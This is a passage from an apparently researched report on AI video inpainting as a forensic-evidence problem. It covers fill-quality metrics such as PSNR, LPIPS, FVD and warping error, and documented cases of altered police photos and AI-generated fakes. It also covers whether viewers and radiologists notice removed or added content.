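|---|---|---|---|
| ProPainter | 2.95 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| DiffuEraser | 2.95 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| ROSE | 3.00 | 2.05 | 1.85 |
| EffectErase | 3.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| EffectLearner | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.95 |

Every method scored at least as high for removing the object as for removing its effects, such as shadows and reflections, and the older methods scored about a full point lower on effects. Leftover shadows and reflections are therefore worth checking for in a suspect clip. EffectLearner's near-perfect scores call for some caution. Every average is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be if 20 people each gave one overall rating per method. In ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, EffectLearner had a smaller lead in removing effects, at 3.55 against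 3.23 for EffectErase, and EffectErase scored slightly higher for keeping the background.

Hair and mirror reflections remain difficult to remove. Incomplete versions of the remover by Liu and colleagues left behind strands of a woman's hair and her reflection. Removers also erase too much. When EffectLearner removed a cat that partly hid another cat on a patterned sofa, it smoothed away the pattern and distorted the picture near the second cat. In a blurred shot of a dog running behind thin poles, it deleted parts of the poles along with the dog.

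## Measuring whether a fill is coherent and correct

Most of the scores quoted so far compare a fill with a known background. The result depends on which differences the metric counts and which pixels it covers.

### Pixel error and learned features

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference in brightness between the fill and the original:

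PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR is better, and each 3-decibel increase means half the squared error. Suppose a removed person hid a window blind whose slats alternate between pixel values of 100 and 140. A program that draws the slats sharply, but one slat too low, is wrong by 40 everywhere and scores 16.1 decibels. A flat patch of 120 is wrong by only 20 and scores 22.1 decibels, although it looks nothing like a blind. In *PROVE*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) also found that running diffusion removers with fewer denoising steps often raised PSNR while making the picture visibly worse.

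The score also depends on the area measured. If the hole covers 5% of the frame and the rest is untouched, scoring the whole frame instead of only the hole divides the MSE by 20 and adds 13 decibels, which raises the flat patch's score to 35.1. Qi and colleagues score only the hole, which is probably the main reason ProPainter gets 20.19 decibels on the DAVIS videos in their study but 34.47 in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

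LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares features instead of brightness. A network trained to classify photographs processes both pictures, and the score adds up the differences between their features:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(p) − bₗ(p))‖²

Here aₗ(p) and bₗ(p) are the two pictures' features at position p in layer l, scaled to the same length. Layer l has Nₗ positions, and wₗ holds a weight for each feature (⊙ means multiplying feature by feature). A lower score is better. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements of which of two altered patches looked closer to an original, and used some of them to set the weights. Squared error agreed with people's choices 63% of the time, and unweighted features from classification networks agreed 67 to 69% of the time. A typical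 person would reach only about 74%, because people don't always agree with each other.

LPIPS penalizes blur more than PSNR does, but it still compares each position with the same position in the original, so bricks drawn a few pixels too far left count as an error. The human judgements used to develop it also covered patches only 64 pixels wide, too small to show whether a door is in a sensible place.

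### Fréchet video distance

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares two sets of videos. A network trained to recognize human actions turns each video into a list of features. The score then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the real set (R) and the generated set (G):

FVD = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

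where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real videos have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the filled ones have 6 and 1, FVD is 1 + 1 = 2.

The formula does not compare each fill with its own original. If half the clips in a test show an open door and half a shut one, a program could get every door wrong and still produce the right mean and spread. The score also depends on the number of videos. Unterthiner and colleagues found that even two random samples from the same collection have a distance above zero.

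FVD is also less sensitive to flicker than one would expect of a video measure. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024), Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues warped every frame of a set of videos in the same way, for a score of 317.10. When they used slightly weaker warps that differed from frame to frame, making the picture visibly wobble, the score improved to 310.52. In a wider test on face videos, adding such inconsistency raised FVD by only 3.6%. Ge and colleagues trace the problem to FVD's action-recognition network, which can often identify an action from a still picture. For example, playing the saxophone is the only action in its training data that involves a saxophone. Using features from a network trained without labels made the score much more sensitive to the wobble.

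*Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* adds that FVD barely detects unrealistic repetition over time. A fill that repeats the same few seconds of moving leaves could therefore score well. It also reports that the 2022 paper found published FVD values hard to compare, because details as small as image compression settings change them.

### Warping error and other tests of steadiness

Warping error measures flicker directly. The program follows each point in the hole to the next frame and checks how much its colour changes:

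E = (1/N) Σₚ ‖y_t(p) − y_{t+1}(p + F(p))‖²

Here y is the finished video, F is the optical flow of the intact video, and N is the number of hole pixels whose flow passes the forward-backward check. Suppose a point on a real wall has brightness 120, 123, 119 and 121 in four frames because of sensor noise. Its average squared change between frames is (9 + 16 + 4)/3, or about 9.7. A smooth fill that stays at 120 scores 0, better than the real wall. For the same reason, ProPainter's fill had half the error of the real video in unrecoverable areas. Qi and colleagues therefore list the real video's error alongside the others, and a fill that scores well below it is too smooth.

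Szeto and Corso (2021), in *The DEVIL is in the Details*, found the same problem with a different measure. They measure steadiness by taking a patch from the middle of the hole and looking for its best match nearby in the next frame. On large holes, the network from *Deep Video Inpainting* had the second-highest steadiness of seven methods but the worst LPIPS, because its fills were blurred.

Szeto and Corso's benchmark, DEVIL, lays computer-generated masks over 1,250 clips of scenery. The clips have no foreground objects, so the whole background is known. The researchers tested inpainting methods on ten subsets, each with one property fixed as low or high, such as camera movement or mask size. Small masks that move a lot were the easiest to fill, since they leave more of the background visible in other frames. Across eight combinations of measure and subset, four different methods came first.

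DFVI's fills looked more like real footage on clips where running water covered much of the frame (FID 3.40) than on clips without it (FID 5.97). But they matched the hidden originals less well, with LPIPS worsening from 0.00275 to 0.00362. Szeto and Corso call fills that look real but differ from the original "alternate realities". The LPIPS values are tiny because they are measured over the whole frame.

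### Sorting the hole by what other frames show

A single score for the hole mixes recoverable and unrecoverable content. Qi and colleagues separated the two on 50 DAVIS clips of up to 96 frames. They ran the point tracker AllTracker on the intact clips, forwards and backwards from every frame with hidden pixels. A hidden pixel counts as recoverable if the tracker confidently finds the same point in another frame, inside the picture and outside that frame's hole. They grouped recoverable pixels by their distance to the nearest such frame. The tracker makes mistakes, so the groups are estimates.

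They ran five methods on the clips. ProPainter and E2FGVI-HQ, the high-resolution version of E2FGVI, copy content along optical flow, and the other three are diffusion removers. The table gives LPIPS for the whole hole and for three of the groups, then PSNR and warping error (in thousandths) for the whole hole. The real video's warping error was 1.30.

| Method | LPIPS, whole hole | Visible 1–5 frames away | Visible 31+ frames away | Never visible | PSNR | Warping error |
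|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPainter | 0.273 | 0.194 | 0.363 | 0.412 | 20.19 | 1.47 |
| E2FGVI-HQ | 0.231 | 0.169 | 0.302 | 0.360 | 20.16 | 1.77 |
| DiffuEraser | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.282 | 0.325 | 18.56 | 2.95 |
| MiniMax-Remover | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.225 | 0.302 | 18.82 | 3.94 |
| ROSE | 0.209 | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.316 | 17.20 | 5.90 |

ProPainter has the best PSNR and the warping error closest to the real video's, but the worst LPIPS. MiniMax-Remover has the best LPIPS for the whole hole, at 0.194 against 0.231 for E2FGVI-HQ. Its lead is larger where no frame shows the background, at 0.302 against 0.360. Where the background is visible within five frames, E2FGVI-HQ is slightly better, at 0.169 against 0.172.

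Some pixels are harder than others for every method, so Qi and colleagues compare how the gap between two methods changes from one group to another. This is a difference-in-differences. For MiniMax-Remover and E2FGVI-HQ, the figures in the table give

(0.172 − 0.169) − (0.302 − 0.360) = 0.003 + 0.058 = 0.061

A positive value means that MiniMax-Remover does relatively worse where the answer is visible nearby, though it could still be the better method in both groups.

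Qi and colleagues report 0.047 for this pair, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.065. Their figure differs from the table's 0.061 because they calculate a value for each clip and average those values, leaving out clips with too few pixels in either group. The table pools all pixels, so clips with large holes count for more. Suppose one clip has a value of 0.07 and another has −0.01, and the first has nine times as many pixels in both groups. Pooling gives 0.062, while averaging gives 0.03.

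The other two diffusion removers show the same pattern against E2FGVI-HQ, with 0.046 for DiffuEraser and 0.056 for ROSE. Repeating the runs with different starting noise barely changed these values, but the effect varies from clip to clip and reverses in some. The pattern also held on 80 real scenes filmed with and without an object for MiniMax-Remover and ROSE, the two diffusion removers tested there.

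The flicker results are less clear because they depend on how the errors are averaged. When Qi and colleagues pooled all pixels, the diffusion removers' extra warping error was largest near visible background. When they averaged by clip, the warping errors of DiffuEraser and MiniMax-Remover exceeded ProPainter's by more where the background was never visible.

### Trying to reuse the visible background

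When Qi and colleagues copied the visible colours into the recoverable pixels, LPIPS in those pixels fell to about 0.13 for all five methods. However, the copies came from different frames and left seams, and ProPainter's warping error rose from 1.47 to 2.54. The test also needed the intact video to track the hidden points, so it could not remove an object from ordinary footage.

They then tried to supply the visible colours while a diffusion model was still generating the fill, without retraining the model. This method, evidence-guided sampling, encodes the copied colours as latents z and mixes them into the model's current estimate of the clean video at each step:

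new estimate = (1 − a)·estimate + a·z

The weight a is higher where the tracker has found more of the background. It drops to 0 near the end so the model can smooth the joins.

On 31 held-out DAVIS clips, with colours tracked on the intact video, the method closed 43% of the gap between MiniMax-Remover and the copied version, and 56% of the gap for ROSE. The gain for MiniMax-Remover could be due to chance.

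In real use, the tracker has to work on a video whose holes ProPainter has already filled roughly. Qi and colleagues tested this on the 31 clips and 79 of the real scenes, and neither model met the criteria for success they had set beforehand. LPIPS worsened by 0.001 for MiniMax-Remover, within the margin of error, and by 0.051 for ROSE. For MiniMax-Remover they used an earlier version that mixes in the colours after each step, because it had done better in pilot tests. Poor colours may be part of the cause. When they restricted MiniMax-Remover to pixels that both kinds of tracking had found, the colours from the intact video improved LPIPS by 0.006, again within the margin of error, while those from the roughly filled video worsened it by 0.021.

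### Comparing scores with people's judgements

The 80 real scenes come from PROVE. Li, You and colleagues filmed each scene from a tripod, removed the object, filmed the scene again within two minutes, and added artificial camera movement. Another 100 videos show harder scenes, such as crowds and puddles with several reflections, and have no version without the object.

Their measure of spatial coherence, RC-S, needs no original. The program crops the picture around the hole and slides a small window across it. In each window it compares the network features x inside the hole with the features y outside:

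MMD² = mean K(x, x′) + mean K(y, y′) − 2·mean K(x, y)

K is the similarity of two features, equal to 1 if they are identical. If the features within each side are identical and the similarity across the edge is 0.9, the result is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the similarity across the edge is 0.5, the result is 1, a much worse match. RC-S averages these results over the windows.

Li and colleagues tested a score by asking 20 people to rank the results of four removal methods, then using Kendall's τ to measure how closely the score's ranking agreed with theirs. Four results form six pairs, so if the score and the people order five pairs the same way and one differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A value of −1 means the rankings are exactly opposite.

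| Score | ROSE benchmark | 80 real pairs | 100 harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, whole frame | 0.36 | 0.38 | no original |
| LPIPS, whole frame | 0.24 | 0.33 | no original |
| LPIPS, hole only | 0.68 | 0.68 | no original |
| PSNR, outside the hole only | 0.23 | 0.26 | −0.66 |
| RC-S | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

When no original exists, researchers often compare only the pixels outside the hole with the input. On the harder videos, this ranked methods in nearly the opposite order from people. The score penalizes a method for correctly erasing an object's shadow outside the hole, and is perfect if the method leaves the shadow untouched. On the two video benchmarks with originals, LPIPS inside the hole agreed with people about as well as RC-S did, so much of the problem with reference-based scores comes from which pixels they compare. On a set of still photographs, LPIPS inside the hole agreed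 with people clearly less well than RC-S did (0.19 against 0.31).

Some scores that don't use a reference are poor at detecting blur. Li and colleagues blurred the masked part of photographs and compared the scores of the sharp and blurred versions. RC-S was better for the sharp version every time. ReMOVE, an older score, was better for the sharp version in 60% of cases, and another score, CFD, in 49%, which is about chance.

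For video, a companion score, RC-T, compares the features of the fill in consecutive frames. Li and colleagues tested it by dropping or replacing frames in good results, and RC-T worsened steadily as the damage increased. They did not check it against people's rankings, because small flickers are hard to rank. Since RC-T compares the fill only with itself, a motionless grey patch should still score well.

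*VOR-Bench* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had fifteen people, in groups of five, rate 1,500 videos from ten methods. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for how completely the object was gone, how well the fill blended in, and whether the result made physical sense. The raters agreed most closely on whether the object was gone and least on physical sense.

Huang and colleagues also ranked the ten methods by a combination of PSNR, LPIPS and a third standard measure, SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Agreement between two rankings of n methods is

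ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 102, so ρ = 1 − 612/990 = 0.38. ProPainter alone accounts for 49 of the 102, because the standard scores put it second and people put it ninth. But Huang and colleagues calculated these scores outside the hole, so the result doesn't show that a comparison inside the hole would fail.

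Their own scorer, a vision-language model trained on people's ratings of 3,299 edited videos, reached 0.98. Those ratings used the same three scales and covered the same kinds of video, which probably helped. On DAVIS it reached 0.91. The scorer receives the original recording and the edited one, but no footage of what was behind the object, so it can rate how plausible a filled-in wall looks but can't determine whether a wall was really there.

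### What a score can show about disputed footage

Without the original, an examiner of a disputed recording can't calculate PSNR, LPIPS or the version of warping error used here. A program's high scores in published tests are averages over other scenes, so they don't establish that a particular fill is correct. Even a high score on the disputed scene wouldn't rule out an important error. Suppose the fill for a 200-by-200-pixel hole is perfect except that it leaves out a 10-by-10-pixel phone whose pixel values differed from the background by 100. The MSE is 100 × 100² / 40,000 = 25, which gives a PSNR of 34.2 decibels, far better than the best methods managed in the recoverability study.

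Scores that don't need the original can be calculated on a disputed clip, but they measure plausibility rather than correctness. Li and colleagues give the example of a kitchen sink removed from a rendered scene. The true background has a recess where the sink was, but several programs drew a tiled countertop. The countertop looks reasonable, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may score it above a fill closer to the true background.

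True backgrounds can also score badly. In another example, a doll hides part of a bicycle. CFD counted the real bicycle seat behind the doll as an invented object and scored the true background worse than the picture with the doll still in it. A good score can show that a fill is plausible, or that it came close to a known background in a test, but it can't establish what was behind the mask in a disputed recording, and a poor score doesn't prove that anyone altered the footage.

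## How recordings have been altered and what the changes assert

A fill matters as evidence when it changes a fact that someone uses the recording to prove. Erasing a paper cup from a scene makes no difference in most disputes, but it could decide a case in which police found the defendant's DNA on that cup. The table therefore sorts alterations by the factual claim they change rather than by the program that made them.

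| Alteration | Claim it changes | Example in court |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a person or object | Absence | A customer sues a shop over a fall, and the shop's video no longer shows the puddle. |
| Replacing a person or object | Identity | After a hit-and-run, the car in the video has another driver's number plate. |
| Inserting a person or object | Presence | A gun appears in the hand of a man whose hands were empty. |
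| Changing an action | Conduct | In a video of a fight, the man who stepped back now throws the first punch. |
| Filling a covered or blurred area | Knowledge the camera never had | A program turns a grey smudge into a readable number plate, and a lawyer reads it out to the jury. |

NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, warns about photographs with someone removed and videos with a gun added to a client's hands. A single edit can also change several claims. Erasing a knife from a man's hand, for example, removes a weapon from the scene and makes a stabbing look like a punch.

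Footage showing that nobody was present can be enough to decide a case. Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) describes someone who claimed for their own injuries and their mother's after a minor car accident. The other driver's dashcam showed that nobody had been in the car, so the insurer, Admiral, rejected the claim. Nothing suggests that this footage was false, but a forger could seek the same result by erasing two people from footage of a real accident.

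The altered part of such a recording can be very short. Suppose an hour of security video seems to show that nobody used a side door. At 25 frames a second, the hour has 90,000 frames. Someone who crosses the view in three seconds appears in 75 of them, so removing that person changes less than 0.1% of the frames. An examiner who looked at one frame every ten seconds would have a 30% chance of seeing an altered one.

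An examiner can check details of an inserted gun, such as its size, its shadow and the way the hand holds it, but after a good removal there is only background to inspect.

Filling in a covered or blurred area differs from changing a clear one because no better original exists. If someone changed a legible number plate, the camera's own file still shows the right one, but if someone sharpened an unreadable plate, the camera's file shows only the smudge. Comparing that file with the sharpened version can prove that the program added the characters, but it can't reveal the real ones.

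### Police photographs with unintended changes

Several documented cases began with someone trying to tidy up a picture. In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a bass guitar they had recovered more than three years after its theft. They described it as a Fender worth $4,299, but the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters mocked the price. The manager of the music shop that got the guitar back said it was a Fender.

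After questions from the broadcaster RNZ, police deleted a Facebook post showing a stolen guitar and admitted that a staff member had used AI to improve the photo's focus, against police rules. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) relays RNZ's account, and the site says AI wrote the article. The Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* also reports the admission. Police have not named the tool or said how much of the picture it redrew, so the method is unknown.

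The edit changed the guitar's apparent brand. A blurred logo may not contain enough detail to identify the brand, and the program filled in a plausible logo. The mistake did not harm the investigation, because officers had traced the guitar through the serial number in an online listing. It could have mattered if the photograph had been the only record of the guitar.

In June 2026, Vancouver police posted a picture of seized drugs and cash in which $50 notes appeared to have the number 20 on them. A spokesman told CTV News that the department had used software to edit out the names of the accused. *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash* (Steacy, 2026) reports that the picture had a "made with AI" label on X but not on Facebook.

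Police have acknowledged editing only the names. The wrong numbers on the banknotes look like a side effect, which would fit a program that redrew the whole frame, but the department did not name the software, so the method is again unknown. Police replaced the picture with the original photograph, cropped to leave out the names, which protects the accused just as well without adding false details.

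In a similar case in Westbrook, Maine, an officer asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The program also changed the packaging and other details. The department's statement, quoted in Police Magazine, says "none of us caught it or realized it", but people on Facebook noticed the changes. Changes so far from the badge suggest that the program regenerated the whole frame, although the police did not describe the process that way.

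All three pictures were stills for social media, and there is no sign that anyone offered them in court. In each case, a program asked to make one edit also changed other things, a risk described earlier.

### The unmasked immigration agent

On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask. Users of X uploaded stills from the video and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask. Pictures of an unmasked man soon spread as photographs of the agent. Lead Stories (2026) confirmed that Grok had made them from screenshots, and that no recording showed the agent without his mask.

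Filling in the covered part of a face is in effect inpainting, but Grok may have redrawn the whole picture. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found one version in which the man points with one hand and others in which he smiles or holds his phone with both hands. The smile could fit inside the filled area, but the different hand positions mean either that Grok redrew more than the face or that users started from different frames.

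The generated face could not identify anyone. If the visible part of the agent's face would fit one man in a thousand, it would fit 1,000 men in every million. An invented mouth and jaw don't reduce that number, and only make the picture look like one particular man. Hany Farid, an expert in image analysis at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026) that such enhancement tends to invent facial details. The result may look clear but be useless for identification.

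A name circulated with the picture. At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. One owns a gun shop in Missouri and told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Angry strangers attacked his Facebook page, and Meta then removed his personal account and denied his appeal. Another is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it believed it was facing a coordinated disinformation campaign.

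It is not clear how much the picture contributed to this. NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from, though Tuquero notes that the shop owner resembles the generated face. Several news outlets named a different man as the agent, and the evidence for this did not depend on the agent's face. Officials had said that a car dragged the agent during an earlier incident, and the details matched a court filing that named him.

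### Invented conduct in arrest videos

The clearest documented change of conduct appeared on TikTok in October 2026. Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, describes altered videos of real arrests in which police officers appear to kiss and grope the people they are arresting, mostly women. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI content, found the videos. The original footage seems to come from reality television shows such as *D.U.I.*

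Some of the videos show the arrested person smiling, which implies consent as well as contact, so they misrepresent both people. Some videos came with a notice that they contained AI content and were for entertainment only, but such a notice is easily lost when someone copies a clip. TikTok removed the examples that Dupré's publication, *Futurism*, had flagged.

Dupré does not name the tool or method used. The makers could have changed part of each frame or generated a new scene from a still. They placed each false scene before a longer video of the arrest, so viewers see invented conduct and then real footage of the same people. This combines intra-frame tampering with the insertion of new frames.

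If the footage came from television, a broadcast copy could show what really happened. When only one bystander filmed an event, there may be nothing to compare the video with.

### A man pasted into a doorbell photograph

In September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the California Superior Court found that the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, had submitted fabricated evidence. One exhibit contained photographs from a Ring doorbell camera. Berman quotes the judge's finding that a man "was stitched into the photograph". He was in colour against a black-and-white background, and the lighting, contrast and sharpness did not match either.

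This alteration changed who appeared to be present, and it is the only proven case in this report in which someone offered altered camera images to a court. The judge's description suggests that someone pasted a cut-out of the man into the picture, which isn't inpainting in the strict sense. The software used is unknown.

The same plaintiffs submitted two videos of a supposed witness, which the judge found were made with generative AI. Looping footage and mouth movements that did not match the words helped reveal this, and a third video, which appeared genuine, showed how the real woman looked and spoke. The judge dismissed the case as a sanction, eDiscovery Today (2025) reports. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*, citing NBC News, says this may be one of the first documented cases of a deepfake submitted as authentic evidence.

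### Removal from surveillance, dashcam and body-camera footage

A search of English-language news and court documents found no proven case in which someone removed a person or object from surveillance, dashcam or body-camera footage and offered the result as evidence. The search was too short to rule one out.

The closest case to inpainting is a disputed accusation from Albuquerque, New Mexico. In 2016, Reynaldo Chavez, the police department's former records custodian, swore that someone had deleted images, including one of officers shooting a man named Jeremy Robertson, from a salon's surveillance video. *Affidavit of Reynaldo Chavez* also states that staff could insert, blur or remove images with Evidence.com, the online system the department used for its video. Chavez bases his conclusion about the salon video on "tell-tale signs" but does not say what they were.

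Even if the accusation is true, it may not describe inpainting. The "images" could be whole frames, and deleting frames doesn't require filling anything in. Chavez also says the first twenty seconds of an officer's body-camera recording had gone missing, which would be a cut.

The city hired an outside firm to investigate. According to *$35,000 Worth Of Deflection Will Not Stop FBI Investigation* (2017), a critical blog post, the firm found that the original recordings still existed and called the affidavit "inadvertently or deliberately misleading". IAPE (2017), an association for people who manage police evidence, notes that Chavez had his own lawsuit against the city.

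Experts also disagreed about recordings from the 2014 shooting of Mary Hawkes, another case in his affidavit. KANW (2017) reports that one video expert concluded the police had not altered them. Another, who worked for Hawkes's family, suspected that someone had, but the accusation remains unproven.

A newer British case is also unresolved. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) relays a BBC report that a Derbyshire officer is under criminal investigation, in what may be the country's first such case. It is not clear whether the evidence was footage.

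### Tools available to ordinary users

The altered pictures in Maine and Minneapolis required no special skill. An officer typed a request into ChatGPT, and users of X did the same with Grok. *The new face of insurance fraud*, by SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, shows bystanders removed from a photograph with a short written instruction. Photoshop has offered automatic filling since 2010, and Admiral's fraud team found that someone had used the program to add damage to the rear of a vehicle.

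These examples are all still pictures. Removing someone from a video is harder, because the fill has to stay consistent from frame to frame and the person's shadow has to disappear too. But ordinary users can pay for a commercial video editor such as Runway, and researchers have released the code for some of the systems described earlier. That difficulty is therefore a weak reason to trust a video, especially a short, heavily compressed clip in which small faults are hard to see.

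Access to the recording limits forgers more than access to software does. A shop owner can export a video from their own camera, alter the copy and hand it over. A customer who wants to alter the same video has to get a copy first, and the shop may still have the original.

### How common such falsification is

Nobody knows how often people offer inpainted footage as evidence, and the number of known cases says little about the real number. For a case to become known, someone has to doubt the recording, have the means to check it, find proof, and make the result public. If these steps depend on each other only in that order, then

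P(known) = P(doubted) × P(checked) × P(proved) × P(published)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps happened. Nobody has measured them, but suppose they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The product is 0.015, so about 3 in every 200 falsified recordings would become known. If there had been 50 such recordings, the chance that none of them came to light would be 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%. Under these assumptions, finding no proven cases would be unsurprising even if dozens existed.

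In *Mendones*, the judge suspected other exhibits but wrote that she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The fakes she did identify were crude. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes another American judge, Scott Schlegel, warning that the technology can already produce fakes that many judges would struggle to recognize. Documented cases therefore overrepresent bad forgeries, such as a colour figure in a black-and-white picture. Removals are especially likely to be missing from the record, because they leave no odd object for a viewer to question.

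Many recordings are also never examined. A defendant may plead guilty after seeing the video, or a company may settle. Someone who was not at the event may have no reason to doubt the video.

Counting accusations would give the opposite error, since people can also call a genuine recording false. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa criminal case, the defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but presented no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video in question, according to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026).

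Insurers have more figures, though mostly about photographs. Honest John reports that Admiral links a 71% rise in fraudulent claims to doctored images. In one case, someone tried to claim twice for the same damaged car by submitting a picture of it with a different number plate, so that it appeared to be another car. But Admiral can count only the fraud it catches. If fraudsters sent in 1,000 false claims a year and the insurer caught 100 in the first year and 171 in the second, the count would rise by 71% with no change in the amount of fraud.

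Some altered pictures are discovered only because the person asked to pay knows they are false. SAS describes an Airbnb guest who faced a bill of more than £12,000 for damage to a New York apartment, including a cracked coffee table. She argued that the host had altered the photographs. Airbnb later found that the images had been manipulated, apologized, and refunded her nearly £4,300. The guest knew how she had left the apartment, but a judge or juror watching security footage usually has no first-hand knowledge of the scene.

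## Whether viewers notice, and how altered footage affects testimony

Psychologists have tested how often people notice an alteration from the picture alone and, in separate experiments, how an altered recording affects people who were at the event. These are different problems, because a person who knows about an edit can still believe what it shows.

### Spotting a missing object

The largest test of whether people notice removed objects used photographs. For *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019), Groh, Epstein and colleagues ran a website that showed two different photographs and asked which one had something missing. An AI system had removed an object, such as a boat, from one and filled the gap with an inpainting network. The site revealed the answer after each guess. Visitors from 16,542 internet addresses made 242,216 guesses and got 86% right. Among people who judged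 at least ten images, accuracy rose from 78% on the first to 88% on the tenth, then levelled off.

Allowing for lucky guesses, people saw the fault in 56% of cases at first and in 76% by the tenth image.

Several things made this easier than judging a disputed recording. Visitors knew that one of the two pictures was altered, the fills came from a 2018 network, and visitors had ten practice rounds with the answers, which jurors don't get. For the fills an outside rater judged to be high quality, accuracy started at 75% and reached only 83%. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to tell the pictures' sources apart, since the altered ones came from visitors' uploads and the intact ones from a research collection.

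Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed each person ten photographs, five of them altered by hand. The alteration was an airbrushed face, an added or removed object, a distorted part of the scene, a changed shadow, or all four together. In the first experiment, 707 people classified 66% of the photographs correctly. When people thought a photograph was altered, they had to click on the altered part. They located 45% of the alterations, compared with 24% expected from random clicking.

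The second experiment, with 659 people and new photographs, asked everyone to pick a spot, including those who thought the photograph was genuine. People classified 62% of the photographs correctly, 12 percentage points above chance, but they located 56% of the alterations, 33 points above the rate at which people picked the same spots in the untouched versions. Viewers may therefore provide more information when asked where a picture was altered than when asked whether it was. For 18% of the altered photographs, however, people correctly said that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong place. A witness could likewise be right that a video was edited but direct an examiner to the wrong part of the frame.

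Larger changes to the pixels were easier to notice, with a correlation of 0.80 in the second experiment. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) reported seven experiments in which people were better at detecting larger errors but still performed poorly overall. Object removers often leave shadows behind, but a jury may not notice them.

### Newer fills and edited video

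*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested 153 people on inpainted photographs, with 20 images each. They recognized 63.8% of the inpainted photographs. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the inpainted area, the rate fell to 56.2%, although the inpainted area itself was unchanged. Inpainting programs often restore these pixels, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

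People can look at an edited part of a picture without recognizing the edit. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) recorded where 59 people looked while they judged pictures in which, for example, a cat had replaced a dog. It treats looking at an edit and recognizing it as separate stages.

Of the few recent studies that used video, *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant, because its collection includes 4,000 clips from which ProPainter or DiffuEraser had removed an object. In the study, viewers who were told to look for AI-generated content did much worse on partly altered videos than on fully generated ones. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 30% in one place and over 40% in another.

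Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge real and AI-made clips, including some that a program had extended beyond their original borders. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, and the specialists did no better than the students. The clips came from a collection that mixes generated video with real footage in which a program had replaced a person, changed the lighting or continued the scene. The whole collection had been compressed in the way social media platforms compress video.

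The share of altered pictures people catch means little without the share of genuine pictures they wrongly suspect, so the table gives both.

| Study | Material | Altered, judged altered | Genuine, judged altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | photographs edited by hand | 60% | 28% |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | photographs edited by hand | 65% | 42% |
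| *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* | inpainted photographs | 64% | 28% |
| the same | inpainted, original surroundings restored | 56% | 28% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | video extended beyond its borders | 49% | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | generated and edited video, compressed | 45% | 33% |

Suppose 10 of 100 recordings are altered and viewers perform as they did in the last row. They would suspect 4 or 5 of the altered recordings and about 30 of the 90 genuine ones, so only about one suspicion in eight would be correct. An untrained viewer's impression that a clip looks fake or real is therefore weak evidence.

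### Radiologists and altered scans

Experts may do better with the kinds of pictures they know well. *CT-GAN* (2019) tested this with CT scans of lungs, which are stacks of X-ray slices. It used a network that fills a small cube inside the stack with either a tumour or healthy-looking tissue.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any were altered. The researchers had removed every visible nodule (a small lump that may be cancer) from 30 scans, added nodules to another 30 and left 20 alone. On the untouched scans, 59 of the 60 diagnoses were right. But the radiologists found cancer in 89 of the 90 diagnoses of scans with added nodules, and found none in 81 of the 90 diagnoses of scans from which the researchers had removed it. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise near one removal.

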